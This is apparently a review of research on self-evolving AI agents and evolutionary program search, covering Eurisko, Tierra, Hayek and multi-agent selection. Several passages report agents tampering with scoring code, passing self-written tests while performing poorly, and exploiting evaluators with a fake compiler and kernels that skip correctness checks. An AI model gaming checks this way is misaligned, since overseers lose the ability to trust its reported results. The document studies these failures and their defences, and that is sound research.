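Only the workflow experiment selected among competing variants. The winning workflow generated three answers and combined them, tending to favor the most detailed one. That presumably helped with ordinary programming, but it also produced more complete harmful programs, which the score did not penalize. The memory experiment had no competing memories, so selection cannot explain the drop. A control with unrelated notes of the same length would show how much of the drop came from adding any text.

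Models that trained on tasks they generated themselves also became less safe, and in one longer run the decline was gradual. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

The results for tools are harder to interpret because the tests do not compare an agent before and after it evolved. They do show that agents handle tools carelessly. When eight models created a tool for one task and reused it in a second, riskier one, on average 65.5% of these cases were unsafe. When agents looked at public code with malicious parts hidden in it, even the best model rejected only 7.3% of the samples. That rate rose to 69.0% with an instruction to assess safety first.

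*SEABench* (2026) compared self-evolving agents with unchanged ones under pressure to behave unsafely. The self-evolving agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged agents in 833 (24%). The tasks were stress tests, so the difference is more informative than either rate. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) isolates the effect of memory by keeping the language model fixed while agents gather experience, including on harmless tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists further tests, including SkillMisevo-Bench, which checks whether problems in an agent-written skill carry over to a new session.

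### Which remedy addresses which cause

| Remedy | Flawed evaluator | Overfitting | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | only if their scoring does not share the flaw | yes | yes, if used once |
| Repeated scoring | no | no | yes, for variation between runs |
| An evaluator that variants cannot edit | prevents tampering, but not the use of weak criteria | no | no |
| Human review of winners | yes, if the reviewer can recognise the exploit | sometimes | no |

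Held-out tests exposed the fake compiler and the evolved contest programs whose public scores rose while their private scores fell. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and the current instruction on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. A held-out test loses its value if researchers use it to choose a winner. If they try ten equally good finalists on a test with an error of 3 points and report the best result, the reported score is back at 54.6.

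Showing the agent the same kind of tests as the held-out ones does not reliably narrow the gap between visible and held-out scores. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

**Repeated scoring.** Testing each of the 100 equally good variants four times and averaging the results would take 400 tests and halve the error, so the best would appear to score 53.8 instead of 57.5. Testing every variant once, then testing the top ten nine more times each and using only the new results, takes 190 tests and lowers the best apparent score to about 51.5. DarwinX similarly retests promising harnesses before they can become parents. Retesting doesn't catch a kernel that avoids the correctness check, because the kernel will avoid it every time.

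**Evaluators that variants cannot edit.** *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) let agents build machine-learning models in a workspace that also contained the scoring code. Agents tried to tamper with that code in about half of the runs. Locking the code stopped the tampering completely but made the median run 25% to 31% slower. It did not stop agents from reading the test answers during training, which needed a separate defence. *BenchShield* (2026) points out that a run can also respect every boundary and still exploit a weak definition of success, which locking the code does not fix.

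Some part of the evaluation should be outside an agent's control, because agents that write their own tests can pass them and still perform poorly. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models improve both Atari-playing programs and the tests for those programs. On Breakout, GPT-5.5's programs passed all of its own tests but averaged 7.4 points, against a human reference score of 30.5.

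The researchers then added a hidden audit that compared each new program with the current one and accepted or rejected the change. The agent saw only that decision. GPT-5.5's average rose to 15.2, and all six models did better than without protection. For five of the six, revealing the audit's scores gave worse results than revealing only the decision. Each model had only three runs, though, and the results varied widely. For one model, returning to the previous version when its own tests failed worked almost as well as the audit.

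Even a yes-or-no answer from a hidden audit gives the agent some information. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a hidden audit reused for many proposals needs a separate argument that its results remain valid. Replacing the audit tasks periodically would limit this problem but require writing new ones.

Human review of the winning variants can catch exploits. People found both of the Sakana exploits, and a complete record of changes made the DGM case easy to spot. Review works best when the exploit is visible in the code, as with a compiler that contains 2,900 lines of stored answers. A database whose parts each look reasonable is much harder to judge by reading.

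A language model can do some of this reviewing. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on programming problems and checked them against human review. A language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases. Such a judge is safer for reviewing variants after the search than for scoring them during it, because the variants have not been selected for high scores from it. But if people review only the final winner, they may not find an exploit until the search has used most of its budget on that variant's lineage.

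## Early programs in which parts spread at the expense of the whole

The kernels and agents that exploited Sakana AI's tests were whole variants. A part can also benefit while the variant containing it gets worse, but only if the system copies or credits the part separately. Several systems of the 1980s and 1990s did one or both, and in some of them parts gained copies or credit without contributing anything.

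### Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic

Douglas Lenat developed Eurisko to discover new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the program kept a record for each concept, including a number called Worth between 0 and 1,000. In a game about designing fleets of spaceships, ships with energy guns kept losing simulated battles because armour could stop the guns, so the Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100. The records also named each concept's creator. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer With a Mind of Its Own*, this was always Lenat at first, but more and more records came to name the heuristic that had produced the concept.

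Heuristics had records and Worth too. Other things being equal, Eurisko ran the heuristic with the higher Worth. A heuristic that had often succeeded could also become the model for new ones.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not see why until he monitored it closely and found that whenever a new conjecture had a high Worth, H59 "put its own name down as one of the discoverers". His paper confirms the often-repeated story of a heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries, but he reports only that H59 gained Worth, not that it multiplied.

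The heuristic H59 could benefit because Eurisko credited heuristics individually and let them edit the records that determined their credit. Heuristics could also edit any safeguard that Lenat added. He eventually moved a small part of the code into a layer they could not edit, much as later researchers protected their scoring code from agents.

Eurisko still worked well enough to win a national tournament of the fleet game in 1981 and again in 1982. But Lenat checked its work about every 12 hours of computing and removed heuristics that he thought invalid or undesirable. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win. He therefore did some of the selecting for what helped the whole program.

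### Blocks of code that multiply inside programs

In genetic programming, each variant is usually a program in the form of a tree, and crossover replaces a branch of one program with a branch copied from another. Altenberg (1994), in *The Evolution of Evolvability in Genetic Programming*, predicted that because crossover copies parts of programs while the evaluator scores whole ones, some blocks of code would multiply within programs and become a new level of replicator.

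A block that survives crossover intact keeps its existing copies, but it gains new ones only if the programs that receive them survive. Altenberg called the relevant quantity "constructional fitness", which reflects a block's chance of raising the score when crossover adds it to a program. This can differ from how well programs that already contain the block perform. Two invented blocks show how the advantage can change during a search:

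| Effect of adding the block to a program | Block A | Block B |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises | 1% | 10% |
| Score stays the same | 90% | 20% |
| Score falls | 9% | 70% |

Suppose crossover inserts two blocks of code, A and B, 1,000 times each. Early on, when scores are improving quickly and only children that beat their parents survive, A gains 10 copies and B gains 100. Later, when neither block raises the score any more and children survive if they do as well as their parents, A gains 900 copies and B gains 200. Altenberg similarly predicted that programs might shift from innovative to conservative code as a population matures.

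This is possible because blocks are copied separately, even though no block has its own score. Block B's early spread helps the search by supplying more code that tends to improve programs. Block A can fill programs without improving them, but it cannot spread by making them worse. Altenberg predicts such selection from a mathematical model, which shows that it can occur but not how often.

### Why evolved programs grow

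In genetic programming, programs tend to keep growing long after their scores have stopped improving. Much of the added code, such as an instruction to add zero or a branch that never runs, has no effect. This growth is called bloat, and researchers have proposed several explanations for it.

Inert code protects working code from crossover by making changes more likely to land where they do no harm. Suppose a program has only 10 instructions, all of them working, and a change to any of them ruins the program 80% of the time. Only 20% of its children then work. If the program also has 90 inert instructions, a random change hits working code only 10% of the time, and 92% of its children work. The longer program leaves 4.6 times as many working children, even though both versions have the same score.

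The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In 2000, Sean Luke reported that preventing one kind of inert code from spreading made programs grow more. He argued that inert code was a result of growth, not its cause.

One explanation for bloat is that crossover can swap branches of unequal size. A branch removed from inert code can be no larger than the inert region around it, but its replacement can be any size, so children that escape damage will tend to be longer than their parents. Crossover methods that swap branches of similar size produce less bloat, which fits this explanation, but limiting the size of each step would also slow growth under the other explanations.

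Langdon reports that above a threshold length, the proportion of programs that compute each type of function no longer depends on length. He gives experimental evidence for tree-shaped programs and a proof for linear ones, which are simple sequences of instructions. With four possible instructions, there are four times as many linear programs of length 101 as of length 100. If both lengths are above the threshold, about four times as many also do any particular job. A search that keeps finding new programs with the same score will probably drift towards longer ones, because there are more of them.

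Langdon and Riccardo Poli also compared runs with and without selection and found that selection caused the tendency to grow. This result rules out crossover alone as the cause in those runs, but it can't be used to choose between the three explanations because all of them involve selection.

Bloat is weaker evidence of conflict between parts and wholes than it first appears. Under the protection explanation, inert code spreads because it helps a program produce working offspring, which is second-order selection on the whole program. Useless code can also persist through hitchhiking, even if it has no advantage. Bloat slows programs and wastes computing, but these effects influence selection only if the search accounts for them. FunSearch, for example, favors shorter programs.

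### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra, Thomas Ray's simulated world of self-copying programs, had no evaluator. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes placing one 80-instruction program in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The program measured itself, reserved space for a child and copied its instructions there. The programs took turns using small slices of processor time, and random mutations changed their instructions. When the memory filled up, the system removed programs, mainly old ones and those that often caused errors.

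A program could write only to its own memory, but it could read and run any program's code. Programs found code by searching nearby memory for a short pattern rather than going to a fixed address, so a program calling the copying procedure could run a neighbour's instead of its own.

One mutation changed the pattern marking the start of a program's copying procedure into the pattern marking the program's end. The program then measured its length as 45 and produced a child that stopped just before the copying procedure. The child could not reproduce alone, but beside an intact program it copied itself using the neighbour's copying procedure. When conditions favoured small programs, this parasite had an advantage over its hosts.

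Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop. They competed with their hosts for space but did not damage them directly. When hosts became scarce, the parasites' calls failed, and the errors moved the parasites up the queue for removal. The hosts then recovered, so the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

The table lists the forms that Ray found, including the responses to parasites.

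| Form | Length | How it reproduced or resisted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite | 45 | ran a neighbour's copying procedure | coexisted with the original program |
| Resistant host | 79 | copied itself and resisted the first parasite | the first parasite soon died out |
| New parasite | 51 | overcame this resistance | coexisted with the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | made parasites copy it instead of themselves | drove parasites to extinction |
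| Social program | 61 | relied on similar neighbours to pass control back to it | could reproduce only in groups |
| Cheater | 27 | sat between two social programs and captured control as it passed | invaded the groups |

When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying procedure, the hyper-parasite never returned control and replaced the location and size stored in the parasite's processor with its own. From then on, the parasite's processor time went to copying the hyper-parasite. Once the parasites had gone, most programs were closely related. Ray thought this favoured the social programs, which saved space by sharing patterns with their neighbours.

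Small differences could decide whether a parasite succeeded. Ray tested 15 kinds of 51-instruction program against the resistant host, and only one could invade.

The community also stayed more diverse with parasites than without them. Ray started one population with hosts of 20 different lengths, and only eight lengths remained after 30 million instructions. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same mixture, 16 lengths remained after 35 million instructions, counting the parasite.

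Parasites could evolve because each program reproduced separately and could use another program's copying code without carrying that code itself. Selection between communities did not oppose them, because nobody scored or copied whole communities. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg write that parasites seem to emerge inevitably in evolving systems of replicators. This applies less directly to a search such as FunSearch, where a separate program does the copying and the variants cannot call it.

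### Single rules or whole rule sets

John Holland's classifier systems, developed from the 1970s, consist of many simple if-then rules. One rule might make a robot turn left when it meets a wall, and another might make it stop when its battery is low. Several rules usually have to act together or in sequence before the system receives a reward, so the designer has to decide what to copy when the system succeeds.

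In the Michigan approach, named after Holland's university, selection acts on individual rules. All the rules belong to one working system, and each has a strength that depends on the credit it has received. The search copies and varies the strongest rules. In the Pittsburgh approach, each variant is a complete set of rules, and the search scores and copies whole sets.

The Pittsburgh approach gives a rule no credit for succeeding at the expense of its set. However, 50 sets require 50 tests in each round, and useless rules can hitchhike with useful ones. If crossover moves rules between sets, the rules can also spread in the way Altenberg described for blocks of code. The Michigan approach can learn while a single system runs, but it needs a reliable way to credit each rule.

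Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, argue that Holland's payment method can reward rules that do harm. Many rules are active at once and they usually share the reward, so a rule can profit by being active when the reward arrives.

Suppose three useful rules always succeed and split a reward of 10 equally, so each receives 3.33. A fourth rule joins them and reduces the success rate to 80%. The average reward falls to 8, and each of the four rules now receives 2. A search that copies highly rewarded rules will keep the fourth rule even though it harms the system.

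This problem arises when parts are credited and copied separately. Baum and Durdanovic note that classifier systems rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules, and the problem may help explain why.

### Payments in the Hayek machine

Eric Baum's Hayek machine also rewards individual parts, but it makes them pay for the chance to act. Each part is an agent, a small program with its own supply of money. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum proposed setting prices so that a new agent could enter only if it was worth more than its direct competitors.

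Before each step, the Hayek program holds an auction for control of the task. Each agent works out the state it would produce, estimates the value of that state, and bids that amount or all its money, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays the previous owner and acts. It then receives either the next winning bid or the final reward. Agents that become rich enough create mutated children, and agents that lose their starting money disappear.

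The main test, Blocks World, was to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks between three other stacks. Hayek paid a reward only when the copy was complete. The evolved agents included "cleaners", which removed wrong blocks, "stackers", which added correct ones, and "closers", which declared the task finished. With invented prices and a reward of 10, a short solution might run like this:

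| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 2 | 5 from the stacker | 3 |
| Stacker | 5 | 9 from the closer | 4 |
| Closer | 9 | 10 as the reward | 1 |

The profits add up to 8, which is the reward minus the first bid. A useless agent that tried to act between the stacker and the closer would lose money, because it would have to bid more than 9 to win control and the closer would still pay only 9 afterwards. An agent that damaged the stack would lose more, because the next bid would be lower.

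Two rules help keep agents from profiting at the expense of the whole system. Payments between agents must conserve money, so that one agent receives what another pays. Agents must also have property rights, so that no agent can take control from an owner without outbidding everyone else, including the owner. If agents also make only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing what the whole system earns. In practice, agents begin as random code and make bad trades, but those that keep making them go broke.

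With both rules in force, Baum and Durdanovic's best run of Hayek solved almost 90% of problems with 200-block stacks, using hundreds of agents in sequence. This version had a built-in function that counted correct blocks. Without it, Hayek solved problems of about 50 blocks. The other learning methods the researchers tested reached eight blocks at most, even with the counting function.

### What happened without the rules

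Baum and Durdanovic then broke the rules in several ways.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Random choice of winner, with chances proportional to the bids | never solved problems of more than six blocks |
| Money entered from outside, for example with new agents or through bugs | agents exploited the new source, and cooperation disappeared |
| A tax on computing removed money too quickly | the economy collapsed to nearly random agents |

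In the first case, the system also made no progress on Rubik's cube. Choosing winners at random violates property rights because an owner can lose control to a low bidder. If a useful agent bids 9 and a useless one bids 1, the useless agent wins 10% of the time and pays the owner only 1. Over 100 such auctions, the useful agent has about a 0.003% chance of winning every time. Hayek had a thousand or more agents in some runs, so unsuitable winners would be common.

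The second case resembles Eurisko, where H59's Worth could rise without any other heuristic losing Worth. In Hayek, by contrast, an agent can gain money only from another agent or from the outside reward. Baum and Durdanovic name Eurisko and Tierra as systems that do not enforce property rights.

These tests are good evidence that the rules mattered in Hayek. They show less precisely how much each violation mattered, because Baum and Durdanovic describe the effects of creating and losing money mostly in words. Fair payments also don't solve the problem of finding useful code. On Rubik's cube, Hayek got about halfway and then stalled, because the next helpful agent would have needed a long piece of code that mutation was unlikely to produce.

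Baum and Durdanovic also tried paying agents for creating other profitable agents, a form of second-order selection. After a week, this version did 30% to 50% better than a control that replaced the created agents with ordinary mutants. But the creating agents used so much computing time that the system did no better than the simpler Hayek.

### Credit for components in recent searches

Crediting parts that share one score is still a problem in current program searches. Lin, Nian and Fang (2026), in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, address it by comparing each child with its parent. Their system lists the functions and constants that changed, along with the change in every measure that the evaluator reports:

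C = {n : p[n] ≠ p′[n]} and Δ = μ(p′) − μ(p)

Here p is the parent, p′ is the child, n is the name of a component and μ is the list of measurements. The language model reads the ten most recent entries before it writes the next mutation. When progress stalls, it also sees comparisons with the program the search started from.

The researchers added the records to the search system AdaEvolve and tested this on programs that search documents and rank the results. Across 12 datasets, the average score on held-out questions was 0.346 with the records, compared with 0.323 for AdaEvolve alone. On ten of the datasets, the version with records matched AdaEvolve's final score on the questions used during the program search after a median of 31 of the 100 iterations.

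Part of the improvement came from showing the model more measurements. AdaEvolve averaged 0.358 across three datasets. Adding measurements raised the average to 0.382, and linking them to components raised it to 0.403. But the links helped on only two of the three datasets, and the full system did no better than AdaEvolve on a circle-packing task with a single score.

The records credit components separately, but they do not recreate the condition that helped H59 or Holland's freeloading rules, because the search still scores, keeps and copies whole programs. A function with a good record spreads only if the language model reuses it and the resulting program does well as a whole. The credit can still be wrong. If a mutation changes a useful function and a useless constant together, the record links both to the higher score, and the model may keep or copy the constant.

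Other recent methods are closer to the early programs. Crossover in EvoMAS and Merge in GEPA copy parts separately, but both methods score the combined system. C-Evolve also scores each prompt separately, though largely by the results of the groups it belongs to. If it instead scored prompts on how often they responded or agreed with the final vote, a prompt could again spread without helping its group.

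## Selection between individuals and between groups of language-model agents

Many deployed agents, unlike the prompts in C-Evolve, will earn their own payoffs while sharing a resource with others, such as an online service that slows down under heavy use. An agent can then do better than its neighbours by taking more, even if the whole group ends up worse off. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who copy one another's agents under these conditions.

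### Three games and a copying rule

The agents played three games of 20 rounds each. In every round, each player either cooperates or defects. With n players, of whom c cooperate, the payoffs are as follows:

- **Public goods.** Each cooperator puts one unit into a fund, which doubles the money and pays everyone an equal share. A cooperator therefore receives 2c/n and a defector 2c/n + 1.
- **Collective risk.** Everyone receives 2 if at least half the players cooperate, and each defector receives 1 more in any case.
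- **Common pool.** From a stock S, a cooperator takes S/2n and a defector S/n, and the remainder regrows. If everyone cooperates, a full stock recovers completely each round. If everyone defects, nothing remains to regrow.

Each language model described a strategy in words and then translated it into a short program. The program played the rounds, and its only input was how many other players had cooperated so far. Half the requests were for a Collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half were for a Selfish one. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies in total. Since the programs run without further calls to a model, groups of hundreds were affordable.

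Each simulated user has a model and an attitude, Collective or Selfish. In every generation, users play four games in random groups, and then each user i looks at one random user j and copies j's model and attitude with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(π_j − π_i)))

where π is a user's total payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. If j earned 0.2 more than i, the probability is 55%, and even the largest possible gap gives only 73%, so the rule favours success mildly. A user who switches draws a new program of the copied type. The unit of selection is thus the combination of model and attitude, and the program itself is not inherited. Each of the two traits also has a 0.25% chance of changing at random.

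The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff possible in a game and 100% at the highest.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

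In groups of 64, Selfish users took over in all three games. GPT's Selfish type alone made up 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. Welfare in the collective risk game was 23%, slightly below the 24% that universal defection would produce. Welfare in that game is lowest when 31 of 64 players contribute and just miss the threshold.

### Why small groups help

Willis and colleagues attribute the higher cooperation in groups of four to group selection. When half the users are Collective, the chance that a Collective user's three partners are all Collective too is one in eight. In a group of 64, the chance that all 63 partners are Collective is about one in nine quintillion.

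Random grouping gives Selfish users the same chance of meeting three Collective partners, however, so the Collective attitude can gain only if strategies respond to one another. Suppose half the users always defect in the public goods game. The others cooperate in the first round and continue only while every other player does, which is close to the typical Collective strategy that Gemini wrote. The average totals over 20 rounds are:

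| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 22.6 | 20.0 |
| Defectors | 20.8 | 21.0 |

In any mixed group, a defector finishes one unit ahead of the cooperators, because cooperation collapses after the first round. In a group of four cooperators, each earns 40, and such groups are common enough to outweigh the cooperators' one-unit disadvantage in mixed groups. In terms of the Price equation, selection within groups favours defectors, while selection between groups favours cooperators. With 64 players, all-cooperator groups almost never form, so selection between groups has little effect.

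The effect is weaker than the term "group selection" may suggest. If payoffs had no influence on copying, the Collective share would stay at 50% on average. Compared with that baseline, selection in groups of four still worked against Collective users in the public goods game, though less than in large groups, and slightly favoured them in the common pool game. Stronger selection generally reduced their share. Welfare in the common pool game was also high in large part because Gemini's Selfish strategies, which made up 41% of the population, preserved the stock in small groups.

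Group selection did not stop the Collective attitude from losing out in the collective risk game, where an all-Collective group does not earn the most. With four players, two contributors are enough to meet the threshold, and the group then earns 10 per round. If all four contribute, it earns 8. The models' Collective strategies tended to contribute more often than needed, which let a defector collect an extra unit without endangering the threshold.

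### One group or several

The number of groups matters as well as their size. In a related game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, they lose their remaining units with probability p. Within a group, whoever contributes less has the higher expected payoff, except when a shortfall means everyone is certain to lose everything.

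Five commercial models played this game directly, and the researchers used the payoffs to calculate which model would spread by imitation. When the population was a single group of six agents, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. At 90% risk, the models that selection favoured reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if all five models were equally common. When the population was 30 agents mixed at random into groups of six, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, which almost always contributed its exact share.

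The switch occurred at a population of only seven or eight. An agent that causes its own group to fail loses money along with its neighbours, but this puts it at a disadvantage in selection only if some agents outside the group do better. At low risk, Qwen3-235B won at both population sizes.

Huynh and colleagues also cite a more direct comparison by Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues (2026). In that study, evolving prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection.

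### When levels of selection conflict

A theorem about genetic algorithms helps explain when selection at one level will oppose selection at another. Warrell, Alesiani and colleagues (2024), in *Variational methods for Learning Multilevel Genetic Algorithms using the Kantorovich Monad*, model individuals inside groups, which may themselves belong to larger groups. At each step, the model picks a level at random, and the units at that level reproduce in proportion to their fitness. A group's fitness is

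f(group) = κψ + Σ f(member)

where ψ measures how similar the members are and κ sets how much that similarity matters. If κ is zero, members contribute separately and nothing depends on who is grouped with whom.

In this invented example, individuals of type X have a fitness of 0.6 and those of type Y have a fitness of 0.4. One group contains an X and a Y, and the other contains two Ys, so X starts with a share of 25%. The similarity ψ is 0.5 for the mixed group and 1 for the uniform group.

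| | κ = 0 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness of the mixed group | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Fitness of the uniform group | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Expected share of X after individuals reproduce | 30% | 30% |
| Expected share of X after groups reproduce | 27.8% | 22.7% |

Selection between individuals and selection between groups both favour X when κ is zero. When κ is one, individuals of type X still out-reproduce their neighbour, but the group without any X does better.

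Warrell and colleagues prove that when κ is zero, the expected average fitness never falls at any level, whichever level reproduces. Reproduction in proportion to fitness raises the average by the variance in fitness divided by its mean, which cannot be negative. When κ is zero, a group's fitness is the sum of its members' fitness, so a rise at one level is also a rise at every other.

Above some value of κ, by contrast, every level below the highest has population states in which its average fitness is expected to fall. Conflict need not occur in every state, and the highest level can be free of it altogether, as in one example with two groups of two. In groups of six or more, however, the researchers could construct cases in which even the highest level lost fitness.

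The theorem assumes no mutation, so it does not rule out decline when a language model writes worse and worse variants. It also covers only one kind of interaction, a bonus for similarity, and does not predict the outcome of the three games. But designers can use it to check whether scoring agents and scoring teams should favour the same variants. They should if agents work on separate tasks and a team's score is the sum of its members' scores. The two methods can conflict only if one member affects another, as when a defector uses up a common stock.

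### A market whose rules the agents do not know

In the games, the models had the payoffs when they wrote their strategies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) withheld that information. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered one arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, and neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts received any information about the market.

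Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined an agent 500 for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The other charged one unit for every token the agent wrote, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a mutated copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

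A third, neutral condition had no money. In each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with mutated copies of randomly chosen prompts. Prompts were still mutated and inherited, but success had no effect on which ones were copied. Any trend in this condition must come from chance or from the tendencies of the rewriting model, as in the chains of mutations without selection that Gurkan and colleagues ran on code.

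| Condition (ten runs each) | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the neutral condition, which had no selection, accuracy rose by 29 points, about half the rise in the market with fines. This rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but the rewriting model may well tend to add instructions about careful work. Final accuracy was still significantly higher with fines than in the neutral condition. The increase in tokens was not significantly larger than in the neutral condition, so Pilgrim and colleagues do not attribute it to selection.

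In the market that charged for tokens, selection worked against the drift. The fall from 37% to 10% understates selection's effect because the neutral populations had reached 67% by the same round. Selection was also severe enough that in eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. The surviving prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator", but the average agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end.

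Accuracy fell even though no rule in that market penalised it. The model needs to write out its working to solve such problems, so prompts that saved tokens also produced wrong answers. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Breeders call this a correlated response, in which selecting for one trait changes another.

This failure does not involve a conflict between individual and group selection. An agent's payments depended only on its own answer, so a search that scored whole markets by total profit would have favoured the same terse prompts. Scoring larger groups would not fix the failure, because the score would still leave out what customers want.

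### Pooling experience in Group-Evolving Agents

Some searches deliberately give groups a role. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) modifies the DGM, in which each agent learns only from its own records. The modified method, GEA, picks two parents at a time and pools their past code changes, the log of one task that each failed, and the results. Each parent reads the whole pool before proposing a change to its own code, so the pair produces two children.

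GEA ranks possible parents by

score = α√ν

where α is the share of tasks an agent solves and ν measures how much its pattern of successes differs from those of the four most similar agents. An agent that solves 60% of tasks with a novelty of 0.25 scores 0.30. One that solves 50% with a novelty of 0.49 scores 0.35 and ranks higher.

The researchers ran their own version of the DGM for twice as many iterations, so that both methods produced the same number of agents with the same sequence of language models. A full SWE-bench run cost about $13,000 with either method.

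| | DGM | GEA |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agent | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, third-best agent | 48.3% | 63.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fifth-best agent | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Polyglot, best agent | 68.3% | 88.3% |
| Earlier agents contributing to the best one (SWE-bench) | 9 | 17 |

The two headline scores on SWE-bench seem to come from different sets of tasks. A score of 71.0% corresponds to 355 of 500 tasks but to no whole number out of 60, while 56.7% corresponds to 34 of 60 but to no whole number out of 500. Comparing the third-best agents is fairer because both scores fit the 60-task set. GEA still leads that comparison by 15 percentage points, with 38 tasks solved to 29.

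Sharing appears to explain much of the gain. Weng and colleagues identified nine important tool improvements. GEA's best agent had eight of them, five of which came from different parents, while the DGM's best agent had five. The other four existed elsewhere in the DGM's archive but could not reach that lineage. When the researchers inserted bugs into agents, GEA repaired them in 1.4 iterations on average and the DGM in 5. However, GEA's faulty agent could consult the records of a partner without the bug.

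Selection in GEA acts on individual agents, although the paper calls the group "the fundamental evolutionary unit". Each agent gets its own score, the two highest-ranked agents become parents, and their children enter the archive separately. An agent gets no credit when its records help its partner. This does little harm because sharing is automatic, so an agent cannot hold back its records to gain an advantage. If agents could choose what to share, ranking them individually would reward those that withheld useful discoveries.

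### One constitution for a whole society

Selection acts on groups more fully in a system that evolves constitutions, which are sets of rules written in plain language. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) placed six agents in a small grid world for 40 turns. Two teams of three gathered materials for separate building projects, and agents could send messages, steal or attack. Every ten turns, the simulation removed the agent that had contributed least.

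All six agents followed the same constitution, and the search scored the society as a whole:

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C

Here P is the share of projects completed, V is the share of agents that survive and C is the amount of conflict, with negative totals counted as zero. Since the simulation always removes four agents, V can be at most one third and S at most 0.6. A language model rewrote constitutions over 30 iterations, with three islands that exchanged their best constitutions.

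| Constitution | Stability score S | Projects completed | Actions spent on communication and giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: sabotage, hoard, survive | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
| "Helpful, harmless, honest" | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The evolved constitution has seven rules in order of priority. The first requires agents to immediately deposit any material their team needs, and another allows them to broadcast only to announce that they have found a rich site. Under the "honest" rule, by contrast, agents often announced that they were carrying wood instead of delivering it.

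The baselines are weaker than they look. The "helpful, harmless, honest" rules contain little about the task, and Claude Opus 4.5 received neither the scoring formula nor any test results. It was also told that an agent could carry only one item at a time, although the simulation had no such limit. The search improved the evolved rules over 30 iterations of feedback from the same small world in which the researchers then tested them. The results are good evidence that the search found rules suited to that world, but much weaker evidence of how those rules would work in another.

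Selection could not favour a rule that helped one agent at the society's expense, because no agent's success affected what the search copied. Agents competed to avoid removal, but surviving did not give an agent more descendants. One evolved rule requires agents to stay ahead of their lowest-contributing teammate. This rivalry need not hurt the society, because agents stay ahead by making deposits, which also complete the project.

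Scoring whole societies takes a lot of computation, since each constitution required two complete simulations. The outcome also depended on whether the search found good rules. With a single population instead of three islands, the best scores in three runs were 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536. In the worst run, the search got stuck on rules that made agents send messages constantly.

### From chosen payoffs to deployed agents

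These simulations show that certain conditions are enough to produce an outcome. For example, a market can select for terse, wrong answers without any agent intending it, and imitation can spread selfish strategies through large groups. Researchers can also isolate a cause by rerunning a population with one rule changed, as in the neutral condition.

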